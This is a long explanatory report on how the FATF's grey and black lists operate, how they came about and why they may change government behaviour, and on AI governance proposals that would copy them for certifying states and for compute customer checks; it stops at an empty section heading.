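# FATF grey and black lists as a model for pressuring weakly regulated AI jurisdictions

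## How the FATF puts countries on its lists and takes them off

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Three times a year it publishes a grey list and a black list of countries whose defences fall short of those standards. The official titles are "jurisdictions under increased monitoring" for the grey list and "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action" for the black list. The FATF uses the word "jurisdictions" because some, such as the British Virgin Islands, are not sovereign states.

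Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. A drug dealer might deposit cash in a bank as a restaurant's takings, move the money through companies and accounts in several countries until it is hard to trace, and then buy a block of flats. The middle step usually crosses borders, so one country's police can do little about it alone. A territory that lets people own companies anonymously, or whose banks don't check where money comes from, can undo the work of investigators elsewhere.

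The G7 leaders founded the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989, mainly out of concern about drug money. In 1990 it issued forty Recommendations, under which governments should make money laundering a crime, require banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions, and help foreign investigators. Members extended the Recommendations to cover terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financing of weapons proliferation in 2012. They still revise the text, and in June 2026 they amended the Recommendation on terrorist sanctions so that asset freezes would not hold up humanitarian aid.

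The Recommendations are not a treaty, so no parliament ratifies them and no court can order a state to obey them. The FATF has only about forty members, and most of the world takes part through nine regional bodies built on the same pattern, such as MONEYVAL in Europe and ESAAMLG in eastern and southern Africa. The regional bodies commit their members to the FATF's Recommendations and evaluate them by the FATF's method. The FATF (2026) put the whole network at more than 200 jurisdictions. Membership of the FATF itself still matters because its plenary, the meeting of members that takes all the important decisions, decides who goes on the lists. Russia, a member since 2003, has been suspended since 2023. Jamaica and Nigeria, which belong only to regional bodies, attended the June 2026 plenary as guests.

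### The mutual evaluation

The listing process normally starts with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries and bodies review one country's laws and practice. Both FATF members and non-members undergo these evaluations. The team usually includes specialists in law, financial supervision and policing, supported by staff from the FATF or the regional body.

In a desk review, the team first compares the country's laws and regulations with each of the forty Recommendations and rates technical compliance on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The experts then rate effectiveness, meaning whether the laws and powers produce results. They grade the country from "high" to "low" on each of eleven outcomes that a working system should achieve, such as launderers going to prison and losing their assets. A country can do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness,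 because passing a law takes a parliamentary majority, while building a record of complex laundering convictions takes trained prosecutors and several years.

Most of the evidence on effectiveness comes from a visit of about ten business days, during which the team interviews ministries, police, supervisors, banks, lawyers and estate agents. At least 27 weeks then pass before the plenary discusses the report. In that time, the country disputes the draft, outside reviewers comment on it, and a working group picks out the disagreements for the plenary to settle. After adoption, the report goes through one more check for quality and consistency with other countries' reports. The June 2026 plenary, for example, adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye, and the FATF scheduled publication for September and October. The conditions a report describes are therefore at least nine months old when the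 public reads it.

### From a bad report to the grey list

The FATF refers a country with a poor report to its International Co-operation Review Group if the ratings are bad enough and the country's financial sector is large or risky enough to matter. The country then has about a year to fix the worst faults before the plenary decides whether to put it on the grey list.

Four recently listed countries entered the grey list seventeen to twenty months after their evaluation reports were adopted, based on the adoption dates in the FATF's grey-list statement of 19 June 2026 (FATF, 2026). The gap was seventeen months for Papua New Guinea, eighteen for Bosnia and Herzegovina, nineteen for Iraq and twenty for Kuwait, whose report dated from June 2024 and which was listed in February 2026. In the interval, all four had made some of the changes their evaluators wanted. Kuwait was listed even though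 it had made "significant progress" on the vast majority of them.

Regional panels of officials, called Joint Groups, do most of the detailed work. According to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (FIA, 2025), they meet the countries under review three times a year to hear about their progress and advise them. If a country needs an action plan, the Joint Group drafts it in consultation with that country. The government must also make a "high-level political commitment", in practice a promise from ministers to carry out the plan by agreed dates. The grey list is therefore formally a list of governments that have agreed to cooperate. A government that refuses, or that promises and then does nothing, risks being put on the black list.

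Action plans vary in length. As of June 2026, Kuwait's had three items, including more money laundering investigations and prosecutions over cash carried across the border, while Iraq's had nine and Lebanon's ten. A few items concern gaps in the law, but most require a country to demonstrate results, which it cannot do just by passing a bill. Angola, for instance, must demonstrate a rise in laundering investigations and prosecutions and show that it can freeze without delay the assets of people under terrorist sanctions.

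Listed countries report on their progress before each plenary, and the FATF publishes a new paragraph on each country. A country with no deadline due may skip a report, as Kuwait and Papua New Guinea did in June 2026, and the FATF then keeps the previous paragraph on that country.

The FATF enforces its "agreed timeframes" loosely. Haiti made its commitment in June 2021 and Cameroon in June 2023. By June 2026 every deadline in both plans had expired, and the FATF responded by noting "continued progress" and encouraging both to carry on. It was harsher with Vietnam, which has been on the grey list since June 2023. Finanssivalvonta's *International cooperation* (2026), a running summary of plenary decisions by Finland's financial supervisor, records that in October 2026 the FATF expressed significant concern at Vietnam's pace and promised to consider "next steps" if it saw no tangible improvement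 by the following plenary. The FATF did not specify the steps, but the obvious one for a country already on the grey list is the black list.

### Getting off the list

Delisting, or removal from a list, takes two decisions. The plenary first makes an initial determination that the country has "substantially completed" its action plan. Assessors then visit the country to check that the reforms have begun to operate, that the authorities are keeping them up, and that the political will remains. If the visit goes well, the next plenary removes the country from the list.

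Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco received the initial determination in June 2026 and left the list on 30 October. Counting from each government's commitment, the process took two years for Côte d'Ivoire, two years and four months for Monaco, three years for Bulgaria and four years for the Congo. Algeria and Namibia had gone through the same last step in June. A delisted country keeps working with its regional body, which is supposed to make sure it sustains the reforms.

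The need for a visit can keep a country on the list. Syria and Yemen have been on the grey list since February 2010. The FATF found in 2014 that both had substantially addressed their original action plans on paper, but war kept assessors from making the visit required for removal.

Most countries the FATF has publicly named have since been removed from the process. SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*, a page kept by Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, reproduces the FATF's own tally. By October 2024 the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly named 112 of them, and 85 of those had since made the necessary reforms and left the process. The FATF presents these figures as evidence that public listing works. But the FATF itself decides which countries have reformed enough to leave, and the figures include no comparison with countries that reformed without being named, so they don't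 show how much of the reform the listing caused.

### What the FATF asks of everyone else

The FATF addresses its two lists to other governments and their banks as much as to the listed countries. Readers need to know four banking terms to understand what the FATF asks.

The first is correspondent banking. A bank in Kathmandu with no branch in New York sends dollars there for a customer through an account it holds at a larger bank, its correspondent, which has access to the American payment system. Importers, families living on money from relatives abroad, and the government all depend on such accounts.

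Banks check all their customers to some degree. Enhanced due diligence is a heavier set of checks for customers or payments that look high-risk. The bank finds out where the money came from and who ultimately owns a company, asks a senior manager to approve the relationship, and watches the account more closely afterwards. These checks take staff time, and if a bank concludes that they cost more than it earns from a whole class of customers or a whole country, it may drop all of those customers, including the legitimate ones. This is called de-risking. Countermeasures, the strongest response the FATF can call for, are restrictions on financial dealings with a country, such as a ban on its banks opening branches.

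The FATF asks very little of other countries in how they treat those on the grey list. Its June 2026 statement encourages governments to consider the published findings in their own risk analysis, but does not call for enhanced due diligence. It also states that the Standards "do not envisage" de-risking, and asks countries not to disrupt humanitarian funds, the work of legitimate charities or remittances.

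The black list has two levels. Myanmar is on the lower one, where the FATF calls for enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk. In October 2026 the FATF also pressed Myanmar to deal with large-scale fraud and scam operations on its territory. Iran and North Korea are on the upper level and face countermeasures. According to Finanssivalvonta, the measures against North Korea include ending correspondent relationships with its banks, closing any branches or subsidiaries those banks have abroad, and limiting business with North Korean persons. For Iran, the FATF urges effective countermeasures, such as restrictions on branches and representative offices of financial institutions.

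Iran also has an action plan, from 2016, and the FATF judges that Iran has failed to address most of it. Iran has ratified the UN conventions on organised crime and on terrorist financing, but with reservations that the FATF considers too broad, and its domestic law does not adequately criminalise terrorist financing. If Iran fully ratified and implemented the conventions, the FATF would consider suspending the countermeasures, but Iran would stay on the black list until it had finished the whole plan.

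None of this binds anyone until a government writes it into national law, which governments have done in different ways. In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network sends banks a notice after each plenary. The October 2026 notice, carried in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), advises banks to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their risk-based policies.

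Until 30 June 2026, British law went further than the FATF on grey-listed countries. AAT Comment's *Updated list of high-risk and other monitored jurisdictions as of February 2026* (2026) explained that any business relationship or transaction with a person established in a country on either list required enhanced due diligence, which the FATF said it was not calling for in the case of grey-listed countries. The regulations referred to the lists "as they have effect from time to time", so a decision of the FATF plenary changed the duties of British firms without a vote in Parliament. According to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), the automatic duty now covers only the black list. Firms must still apply enhanced due diligence wherever they assess the risk as high, and a customer's country can be one reason for doing so.

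The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries. According to the Brussels Times' *EU revises high-risk countries list, adding Iraq while removing Algeria* (2026), banks, lawyers, accountants and other gatekeepers must apply extra checks to transactions involving any country on the list, and the European Commission takes the FATF's grey list into account when deciding which countries to include. A grey-listed country outside the EU can therefore face compulsory checks in one of the world's largest markets through a process the FATF does not control, so the FATF's statement alone understates the legal effect of grey-listing.

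### How the lists came about

The FATF had no public lists for its first decade. Its early members rejected the idea and instead reviewed one another and applied pressure in private. By the late 1990s their attention had shifted to offshore financial centres that had never joined and had little reason to. In February 2000 the FATF published 25 criteria for identifying "non-cooperative countries and territories", and that June it named 15 of them, including the Bahamas, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. It added eight more in 2001.

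None of the first 15 jurisdictions listed was an FATF member at the time, so none had a say in the rules or in the decision to list them. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, whose shareholders included most of the world's states, disliked the listings. The FATF stopped adding names in 2002 as part of an agreement that the two institutions would help assess countries. It removed the last country on the list, Myanmar, in October 2006.

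In 2007 the International Co-operation Review Group took over the work, and the FATF began issuing public warnings about particular countries, starting with Iran. After the financial crisis the G20, the group of large rich and emerging economies, asked for firmer action, and in February 2010 the FATF published together the two documents that became today's black and grey lists.

The new lists drew mainly on mutual evaluations, which members and non-members both undergo, whereas the 2000 list had rested on special criteria aimed at non-members. The first grey list had 20 countries, including two FATF members, Greece and Turkey. Bolivia, Kenya and Nepal were also on it. All three later got off the grey list but are on it again today.

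### The fifth round of evaluations

Evaluations come in rounds, each with its own version of the method. The fourth round, which began in 2014, introduced the effectiveness ratings. It ran slowly, and a country could go about ten years between evaluations.

The fifth round is meant to shorten the evaluation cycle to six years. The FATF (2025) described the new process as more time-bound and more focused on risk and results when it announced the round's first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia. Reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore followed at the February plenary in Mexico City (FATF, 2026), and those on Canada and Türkiye followed in June.

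The most important change for listing is the follow-up to each report. Each country now receives a roadmap of "Key Recommended Actions", the few reforms its evaluators think would do the most good, and has three years to complete them. Under the fourth round, a country that avoided the grey list got a long set of recommended actions and fairly loose follow-up. Now even a well-rated country has a plan with a deadline, so the ordinary process is more like grey-listing, but without the publicity.

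It is too early to know how this will affect the lists. The FATF added four countries to the grey list in 2026, all based on reports adopted in 2024, before the new round had produced any.

### The lists after October 2026

The plenary that ended on 30 October 2026 did not change the black list and removed four jurisdictions from the grey list. FATF's June statement, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), had listed 22. Finanssivalvonta's summary of the October meeting mentions no additions, which leaves 18.

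| Status | Jurisdictions | What the FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, upper level | Iran, North Korea | Countermeasures |
| Black list, lower level | Myanmar | Enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take the findings into account in risk analysis; no call for enhanced due diligence |

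The next chance for any of them to leave is the February 2027 plenary, which is also Vietnam's deadline. The Reuters report *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) gave that warning nearly as much prominence as the four removals.

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would copy the FATF's listing process. An international body would set minimum standards for how states oversee advanced AI, and experts would evaluate each state against them. States that fell short would be named publicly and, in some versions, face restrictions on trade in AI chips or services. The model is attractive because the FATF has no treaty and no power to punish, yet ministers in dozens of countries have signed its action plans. Their reasons for signing are much less clear. They may fear for their banks' access to foreign payments, care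 about reputation, or use the list as an excuse to push through reforms they want. AI has no worldwide minimum standard yet, and it may have no equivalent of correspondent banking. The FATF's lists are thought to influence governments, but whether a list of weakly regulated AI jurisdictions would do the same depends first on whether the FATF's lists work, and how.

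## What AI governance proposals borrow from the FATF

AI governance proposals use at least three different parts of the FATF system as models. One is peer review, in which experts from other countries check whether a state has the right laws and whether those laws work. Another is public listing, in which an international body names the states that fall short. Some proposals borrow only the duties that governments place on private firms, such as a bank's duty to identify its customers and report suspicious payments.

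Peer review, public listing and mandatory reporting by banks can each exist without the others. The FATF's members reviewed one another for a decade before they published a list, and American law required banks to report large transactions in the 1970s, long before the FATF existed. An AI scheme could likewise adopt one without the rest. Public listing is the best-known part of the FATF's work, but it gets the least attention in the AI proposals.

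### An organisation that certifies states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest proposal. It calls on states to create an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify states for how well they oversee AI, rather than certifying companies or individual AI models. The scheme covers civilian AI, meaning everything except systems that a government builds for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues left out military AI because they expected arms control to move slowly, while private companies were doing most of the advanced work.

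The proposal for an International AI Organization (IAIO) would have it certify states rather than companies, partly to protect secrets. An international inspector inside the most advanced laboratories would learn how they train their models, and that knowledge could leak or be stolen. If each national regulator oversees its own companies, the IAIO mainly has to examine the regulator. FATF evaluators likewise rate countries rather than individual banks.

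To be certified, a state would need the required laws and the capacity to enforce them. This matches the FATF's distinction between technical compliance and effectiveness. Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's eleven outcomes as a model for judging whether a country's system works.

Under the laws that Trager and colleagues sketch, a government would license the training and release of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation (their example is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations). It would also license the companies that train such models and any data centre above a certain size, such as 1,000 high-end chips. Developers would have to tell the regulator what data and hardware they planned to use. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed customers, account for the chips they bought, and report customers who were training frontier models, meaning general-purpose models capable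 enough to endanger public safety.

Trager and colleagues describe the grey and black lists, in a footnote, as the FATF's version of certification. But a country stays off the FATF's lists unless the plenary names it, whereas under certification every state starts uncertified and has to qualify. A country with a few AI companies and no regulator would be uncertified from the first day, even if no one had reviewed it.

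### Import bans and export controls

Members would enforce the standards through trade, allowing the import or sale of relevant AI products only if every part of the supply chain lay in certified jurisdictions. For instance, a carmaker could lose the right to sell a car in member countries if the car's voice assistant ran on a model trained in an uncertified state. If most large markets adopted the rule, any state with a commercial AI industry would badly want certification. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that governments would have to develop their trade control methods further.

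Members could also refuse to export AI chips, models and other inputs to uncertified states. Even certified states might not receive these goods, since governments restrict chip exports for other reasons too. The proposal is based on existing export control groups for missile, nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Their members tell one another about sensitive sales, and under a "no undercut" policy a buyer refused by one member cannot simply go to another.

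The trade penalties draw more on aviation and shipping than on the FATF. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States. The FATF's closest equivalent is the countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, so an uncertified state would face treatment closer to the harshest form of black-listing than to grey-listing.

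In the basic version of the scheme, the organisation asks members to adopt these restrictions. In a stronger version, a state must write them into its own law before it can be certified. Suppose the IAIO withdrew certification from a country that sold popular AI software. Under the basic version, each member would have to decide whether to stop buying, and each would be tempted to keep trading while the others bore the cost of the ban. Under the stronger version, the ban would already be law in every certified state, and a member that waived it would risk its own certification. Governments that wanted to spare the country would therefore have to organise a change to the international rules, which Trager and colleagues describe as a reversal of the usual problem, since states would need collective action to avoid enforcement.

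The proposal describes two drawbacks of the stronger version. A founding group would need more political will to launch it. If a major market later left, other members might follow, and the agreement could shrink back to the basic version or collapse. As a precedent, the proposal cites some parts of maritime regulation in which mandatory enforcement has worked.

Small states might not be able to afford a technical regulator, so the IAIO would offer to monitor companies there directly, at the government's request, and leave legal penalties to that government. Trager and colleagues are less definite about who would run the organisation. It could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. They suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

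In an appendix, Trager and colleagues say they think the restrictions would probably be legal under world trade rules, provided they reduce the risks from AI. Those rules allow exceptions to protect life, health and essential security interests, but a government may have to show that a measure is necessary. A trade panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

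### Standards and monitoring without a list

The FATF has a smaller part in another 2023 proposal, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues), which describes four possible international bodies. One of them, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help states implement them and possibly monitor compliance. The paper cites the FATF as an example for all three jobs.

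International monitoring ranges from states reporting on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, to more intrusive inspections of facilities, as for nuclear safeguards. Ho and colleagues place the FATF between the two, along with the aviation and shipping agencies, because these bodies examine whether a state has adopted the right rules and in some cases whether it enforces them. Ho and colleagues warn that states would find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring, and that international standard-setting is usually slow while AI changes quickly.

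They also suggest rewards and penalties to get states to take part, including access to AI technology or computing resources and restrictions on imports from uncertified countries. They take the import idea from aviation. Ho, Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both 2023 papers, so the two shouldn't count as independent endorsements of the FATF.

In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Var Shankar of the non-profit Responsible AI Institute recommends the FATF for a different reason, its growth from a club of rich democracies into a worldwide system. The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and that October published principles and a code of conduct for organisations working with advanced AI. China does not take part in the process. The G7 also created the FATF, whose members now include China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia.

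Shankar would copy two parts of the FATF's network. Most countries have a financial intelligence unit, a national office that collects and analyses reports of suspicious transactions. Shankar sees these units as a template for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Regional organisations would adapt the global standards to local risks, much as the FATF's regional bodies do.

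Shankar recommends the FATF in the article's title but counts its mutual evaluations and lists among the elements that "do not easily apply" to AI safety, even though the lists are the feature most people associate with the FATF. Governments might limit access to advanced AI systems or cloud computing in countries where they considered AI use risky, but the G7 would first need to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection.

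### Customer checks for sellers of computing power

Banks must know their customers, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government place the same duty on companies that rent out compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips over the internet.

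The scheme would cover only customers who used roughly as much compute as it took to train the leading models of 2023. Cloud providers would verify these customers' identities and ultimate owners, ask what the computing was for, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they could work out a customer's total compute without looking at data or code. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached it without completing the checks would lose access.

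One suggested sign of a high-risk customer is that it comes from a country on the FATF's black list. This is the most literal borrowing in any of the proposals, since it uses the FATF's list unchanged. The FATF compiles that list for financial crime, so a cloud company using it would treat weak defences against money laundering as a sign of AI risk.

Egan and Heim also draw two lessons from the history of bank regulation. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the authorities fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. When banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide a training run among several cloud companies.

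Most of Egan and Heim's proposal needs only domestic law. But customers who dislike the checks could move to providers abroad, so Egan and Heim also propose an intergovernmental organisation like the FATF to share information about risks and align national rules. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused, though they think the scheme would work better with goodwill.

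*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes a plan for a group of countries to make access to advanced chips conditional on proper oversight of compute. It compares this to access to the American banking system, which it describes as dependent on compliance with FATF standards. The comparison might fail, according to the paper, because most governments want to stop organised crime and terrorism, but some may see loose AI rules as a way to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. The plan would depend on the United States and its partners keeping their lead in chips, and it could hurt the American chip industry.

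Customer checks are the clearest case of a government taking up any of these ideas. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed rules requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report when one trained a very large AI model. The rules would also have let the government order a provider to restrict an account or a whole jurisdiction, but only where foreign customers had a record of using American services for malicious cyber activity. The reporting of training runs was based on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in 2025, while the identity checks originated in an order he signed in 2021. It is less clear whether any government has taken up peer review or public listing for AI.

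### Proposals from 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends governing AI in three layers, with the FATF as the model for the bottom one. Each country would adopt rules for its own cloud companies, and peer review would keep those rules consistent without a treaty. The middle layer would be export controls, and the top layer would be inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper notes that the comparison with finance has a weakness, because financial regulation works through banks, while a developer that owns its data centre may have no outside company between it and its chips.

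*Beyond Training* (2026), which deals with inference, the running of a model after training, draws mainly on the FATF's customer checks and reporting duties. Because inference consists of huge numbers of small requests spread over many providers, the paper finds bank monitoring a better comparison than nuclear inspection. It ranks the FATF regime as structurally the closest of three candidates, ahead of post-approval drug monitoring and aviation incident reporting. It concludes from the regime that firms can check customers on a very large scale and that regulators should adjust reporting thresholds as conditions change. Although the FATF is an international body, the paper considers the comparison most useful for domestic regulation and for rules that cloud platforms impose on their users.

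In 2026, Americans have also discussed a purely domestic model drawn from finance. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described a possible agreement between the AI industry and the administration on a regulator resembling FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a regulator would oversee companies and would not judge other states.

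### What the proposals take for granted about the FATF

Each proposal relies on some claim about how the FATF works, usually made in a sentence or two.

| Proposal | Assumption about the FATF | What the evidence would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | The regime has raised compliance, and this counts as success | Evaluation and listing caused the reforms, and the reforms reduced laundering |
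| Ho and colleagues | Many non-members adopt the standards because they see them as in their own interest | Governments would reform without a serious threat |
| *Governing Through the Cloud* | Unimpeded access to American banking depends on compliance | Banks restrict business with countries that fall short |
| Shankar | Listing can reduce financial inflows and damage an economy | Money flows fall after listing, and because of it |
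| Egan and Heim | A country's place on the black list is a useful warning about customers from there | The list picks out the countries with the greatest risks |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Peer review can align national rules without a treaty | Reviews change what regulators do as well as what the law requires |
| *Beyond Training* | International coordination is what contains evasion | Launderers cannot simply move to the weakest jurisdiction |

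Only Trager and colleagues offer figures. They write that 36% of countries complied with the forty Recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022, and they treat this as a reason to think a similar regime could work for AI. They add in a footnote that trends in money laundering, and therefore the FATF's effectiveness, are inherently hard to assess. They also cite how quickly the G7 set up the FATF to argue that states could agree on the structure of an AI regime within six months of a summit.

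How an AI body should be designed depends partly on why governments adopt the FATF's standards. If they want the standards, as Ho and colleagues suggest, an AI body might achieve a lot with good standards, technical help and regular reviews. If they mainly fear losing access to dollars, or fear that banks and investors will punish them without any state's order (a theory known as market enforcement), a list for AI would need an equivalent threat. Trager and colleagues would use import bans and chip controls for this. Whether these would give enough leverage is a separate question from whether the FATF's lists work.

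## Why a list without sanctions might change what governments do

The FATF asks other governments to take almost no action against a grey-listed country. Scholars disagree about why a listed government might reform anyway. Some point to pressure from banks, others to pressure from powerful governments or to the damage a listing does to a country's reputation. Others doubt that pressure explains much, and think governments reform mainly because the FATF persuades them to and helps them.

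### Banks as enforcers

Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, developed the theory of market enforcement. She argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and a later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), that banks penalise listed countries to protect their own business, without orders from any state.

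The process starts when an assessor that banks trust publishes a rating. A bank in Frankfurt can't easily find out whether prosecutors in Hanoi pursue money launderers, and it earns nothing by trying. The FATF makes this assessment and publishes it to every bank at once. Each bank knows that the others have seen the same list and can expect them to become more careful too.

Banks treat the listing as a sign of risk and cost. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres, Capital Flows and Blacklisting*, by the Bocconi University economist Donato Masciandaro, explains that business with a listed country costs more to monitor and can draw attention from regulators and journalists. Between 2012 and 2015, authorities investigated or fined several international banks over suspicious transactions.

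Foreign banks then lend less to banks in the listed country, ask more questions about each transfer, charge more, or close accounts. This affects the local banks first and their customers soon afterwards, when an importer can't pay a supplier on time. Banks and businesses complain to the finance ministry and the central bank, and ask for the laws that would get the country off the list. In *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Morse's book, Zerden (2022) explains that Morse traced this kind of lobbying in Thailand and the Philippines.

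In the end, the government reforms, because it can get relief only by satisfying the assessors. Asking the FATF to restrain the banks wouldn't help, since the FATF never told them to act.

Morse argues that the theory holds only if the assessor is credible and the countries it monitors compete for capital. She traces the FATF's power partly to its technical expertise, its access to information and its standing as an institution. At least eighteen official allies of the United States have appeared on the grey list, which makes it harder to dismiss the list as a tool of American policy. The European Commission tried and failed to draw up a similar list in 2019, which Morse takes as a sign that the FATF's authority is hard to copy.

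The theory depends on every step working. If banks know a lot about their individual customers, for instance, they may not care much about a country's rating. Morse estimates that banks did move money away from listed states, but later researchers with more data found no such loss and called the belief in it a "rational myth". Ministers may still reform because they expect banks to leave. That fear could work just as well if it were mistaken, at least until governments noticed that listed countries weren't being harmed.

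### Pressure from powerful states

Daniel Drezner, another American political scientist, gives governments the main role. In his account, the United States and the European Union can set the world's rules on almost any economic matter if they agree with each other, because few countries can afford to lose access to both markets. The FATF is one of his main examples. A club of rich states wrote the standards, threatened offshore financial centres with economic harm, and got the laws it wanted.

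Drezner's theory is closer to Morse's than it first appears. A bank that drops a listed country does so partly because its own regulator may fine it for a careless transaction. In the European Union, it may also want to avoid the cost of the compulsory checks on high-risk countries. The market's reaction to a listing is therefore partly a response to law in the largest financial centres. If American and European regulators stopped punishing banks for lapses, a listing would probably lose much of its effect, even if the FATF's evaluations stayed as good as they are.

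Powerful states also benefit from leaving banks to pressure other governments. The US Treasury can itself name a foreign country as a "primary money laundering concern", but doing that to a friendly government causes a diplomatic row. Zerden reports Morse's view that the FATF's list spares the US some of that political damage.

The two theories make different predictions when powerful states disagree. Drezner expects rival standards or stalemate in that case, which means common rules become less likely as China and India grow, according to a review of his work published by the Carnegie Council. Conditions in finance have been unusually favourable to agreement. A payment system becomes more useful to each bank as other banks join it, so one system tends to dominate, and the states that control it can threaten to shut others out. That threat weakens once the target can use another system.

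### Reputation and social pressure

Jason Sharman, a political scientist who studies tax havens, argues that the naming itself damages a country. He treats a listing as a "speech act", a statement that changes the world by being made, as when a judge pronounces a defendant guilty. Once listed, a small financial centre with some weak laws is officially a bad place to keep money, and investors leave or the government fears that they will.

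Sharman and Morse both expect investors to react, but they differ on whether the rating has to be accurate. In Morse's account, banks use the list as information about risk, so they should learn to ignore an assessor who is often wrong. In Sharman's account, even a poor assessment can hurt a country if the organisation issuing it has enough authority. Officials may also want to escape the list simply because they dislike representing a suspect country at international meetings.

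His evidence comes from interviews, press reports, official documents and financial data on seven tax havens, along with Austria and Switzerland. Several of these places faced the FATF and a separate tax campaign by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) at about the same time, so it is difficult to say how much of the pressure came from the FATF.

Companies can suffer in a similar way. When the US Commerce Department blacklists a foreign firm, the formal penalty restricts the firm's purchases of American goods. *The Law and Economics of Blacklisting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) says that blacklisting also damages these firms' reputations and makes it harder for them to borrow, though no official has told lenders to refuse them.

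IFC Review's *The Big Debate* argues that a blacklist can work without much legitimacy if it carries the threat of painful sanctions and the conduct it targets is stigmatized. But the grey list carries no sanctions of its own, so it probably depends more on trust than the black list does.

### When a listing attracts business

All these theories assume that a listing drives money away. Masciandaro has long argued that a listing, though meant as a penalty, could also act as "a carrot" (Oxford Law Blogs, 2016) and bring money in, because criminals and tax evaders look for the weaknesses that the FATF publicises.

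His earlier paper *Combating Black Money* contains a simple model of the choice. A government decides how much dirty money, *Y*, to let in by keeping its rules lax. Each dollar brings a benefit *m*, such as fees and jobs in local banks. It also costs the country *c* in international reputation and *g* in crime at home. With probability *p*, other states catch the country and punish it. It then loses the benefit and suffers a sanction of *tY*², where *t* is the severity of the punishment. In slightly simplified notation, the expected payoff is:

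(1 − *p*)*mY* − *cY* − *gY* − *ptY*²

The sanction grows with the square of *Y*, so beyond some point another dollar costs more than it earns. The government does best by choosing:

*Y* = [(1 − *p*)*m* − *c* − *g*] / 2*pt*

If the expression in square brackets is zero or less, the government gains nothing from lax rules. Naming a country is meant to raise *c*, the reputation cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *m* is 10 cents, *c* is 2 cents, *g* is 3 cents and *p* is one in five, so the bracket comes to 3 cents. If a listing doubles *c* to 4 cents, the bracket falls to 1 cent, and the government lets in only a third as much dirty money. But if the publicity also raises the benefit, *m*, from 10 cents to 14, the bracket rises to 4.2 cents, and the rules end up laxer than before the listing.

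Listing might increase the benefit of lax rules because a haven has trouble convincing criminals that it will stay a haven. They worry that a new government will open the files. A public FATF finding that the country refuses to cooperate reassures them more than anything the country could say itself, which Masciandaro calls the "reluctant friend" effect. He also describes a "false friend", a government that adopts the required laws but still tolerates dirty money, because the income that made lax rules attractive is still there.

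Masciandaro tested part of the model on 130 countries, 45 of which the FATF had reviewed as possible non-cooperators between 2000 and 2004. Poorer countries, those with more foreign deposits per person and those with less terrorism and organised crime were more likely to be among the 45. That fits the idea that governments weigh costs and benefits. But the FATF was looking for offshore centres when it chose the 45, so the result may partly reflect how it chose them. Masciandaro had no data on reputation costs, the part of the model that a listing is supposed to change.

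The advertising argument also fits the list of 2000 better than today's grey list, because a grey-listed government has publicly promised to tighten its rules, which makes it less attractive to launderers. Masciandaro still wanted the FATF to name countries, but to combine this with closer checks by banks and, for countries that held out, a "financial quarantine". Launderers eventually want to spend or invest their money in lawful markets, so even a successful haven needs access to those markets.

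### Persuasion and help

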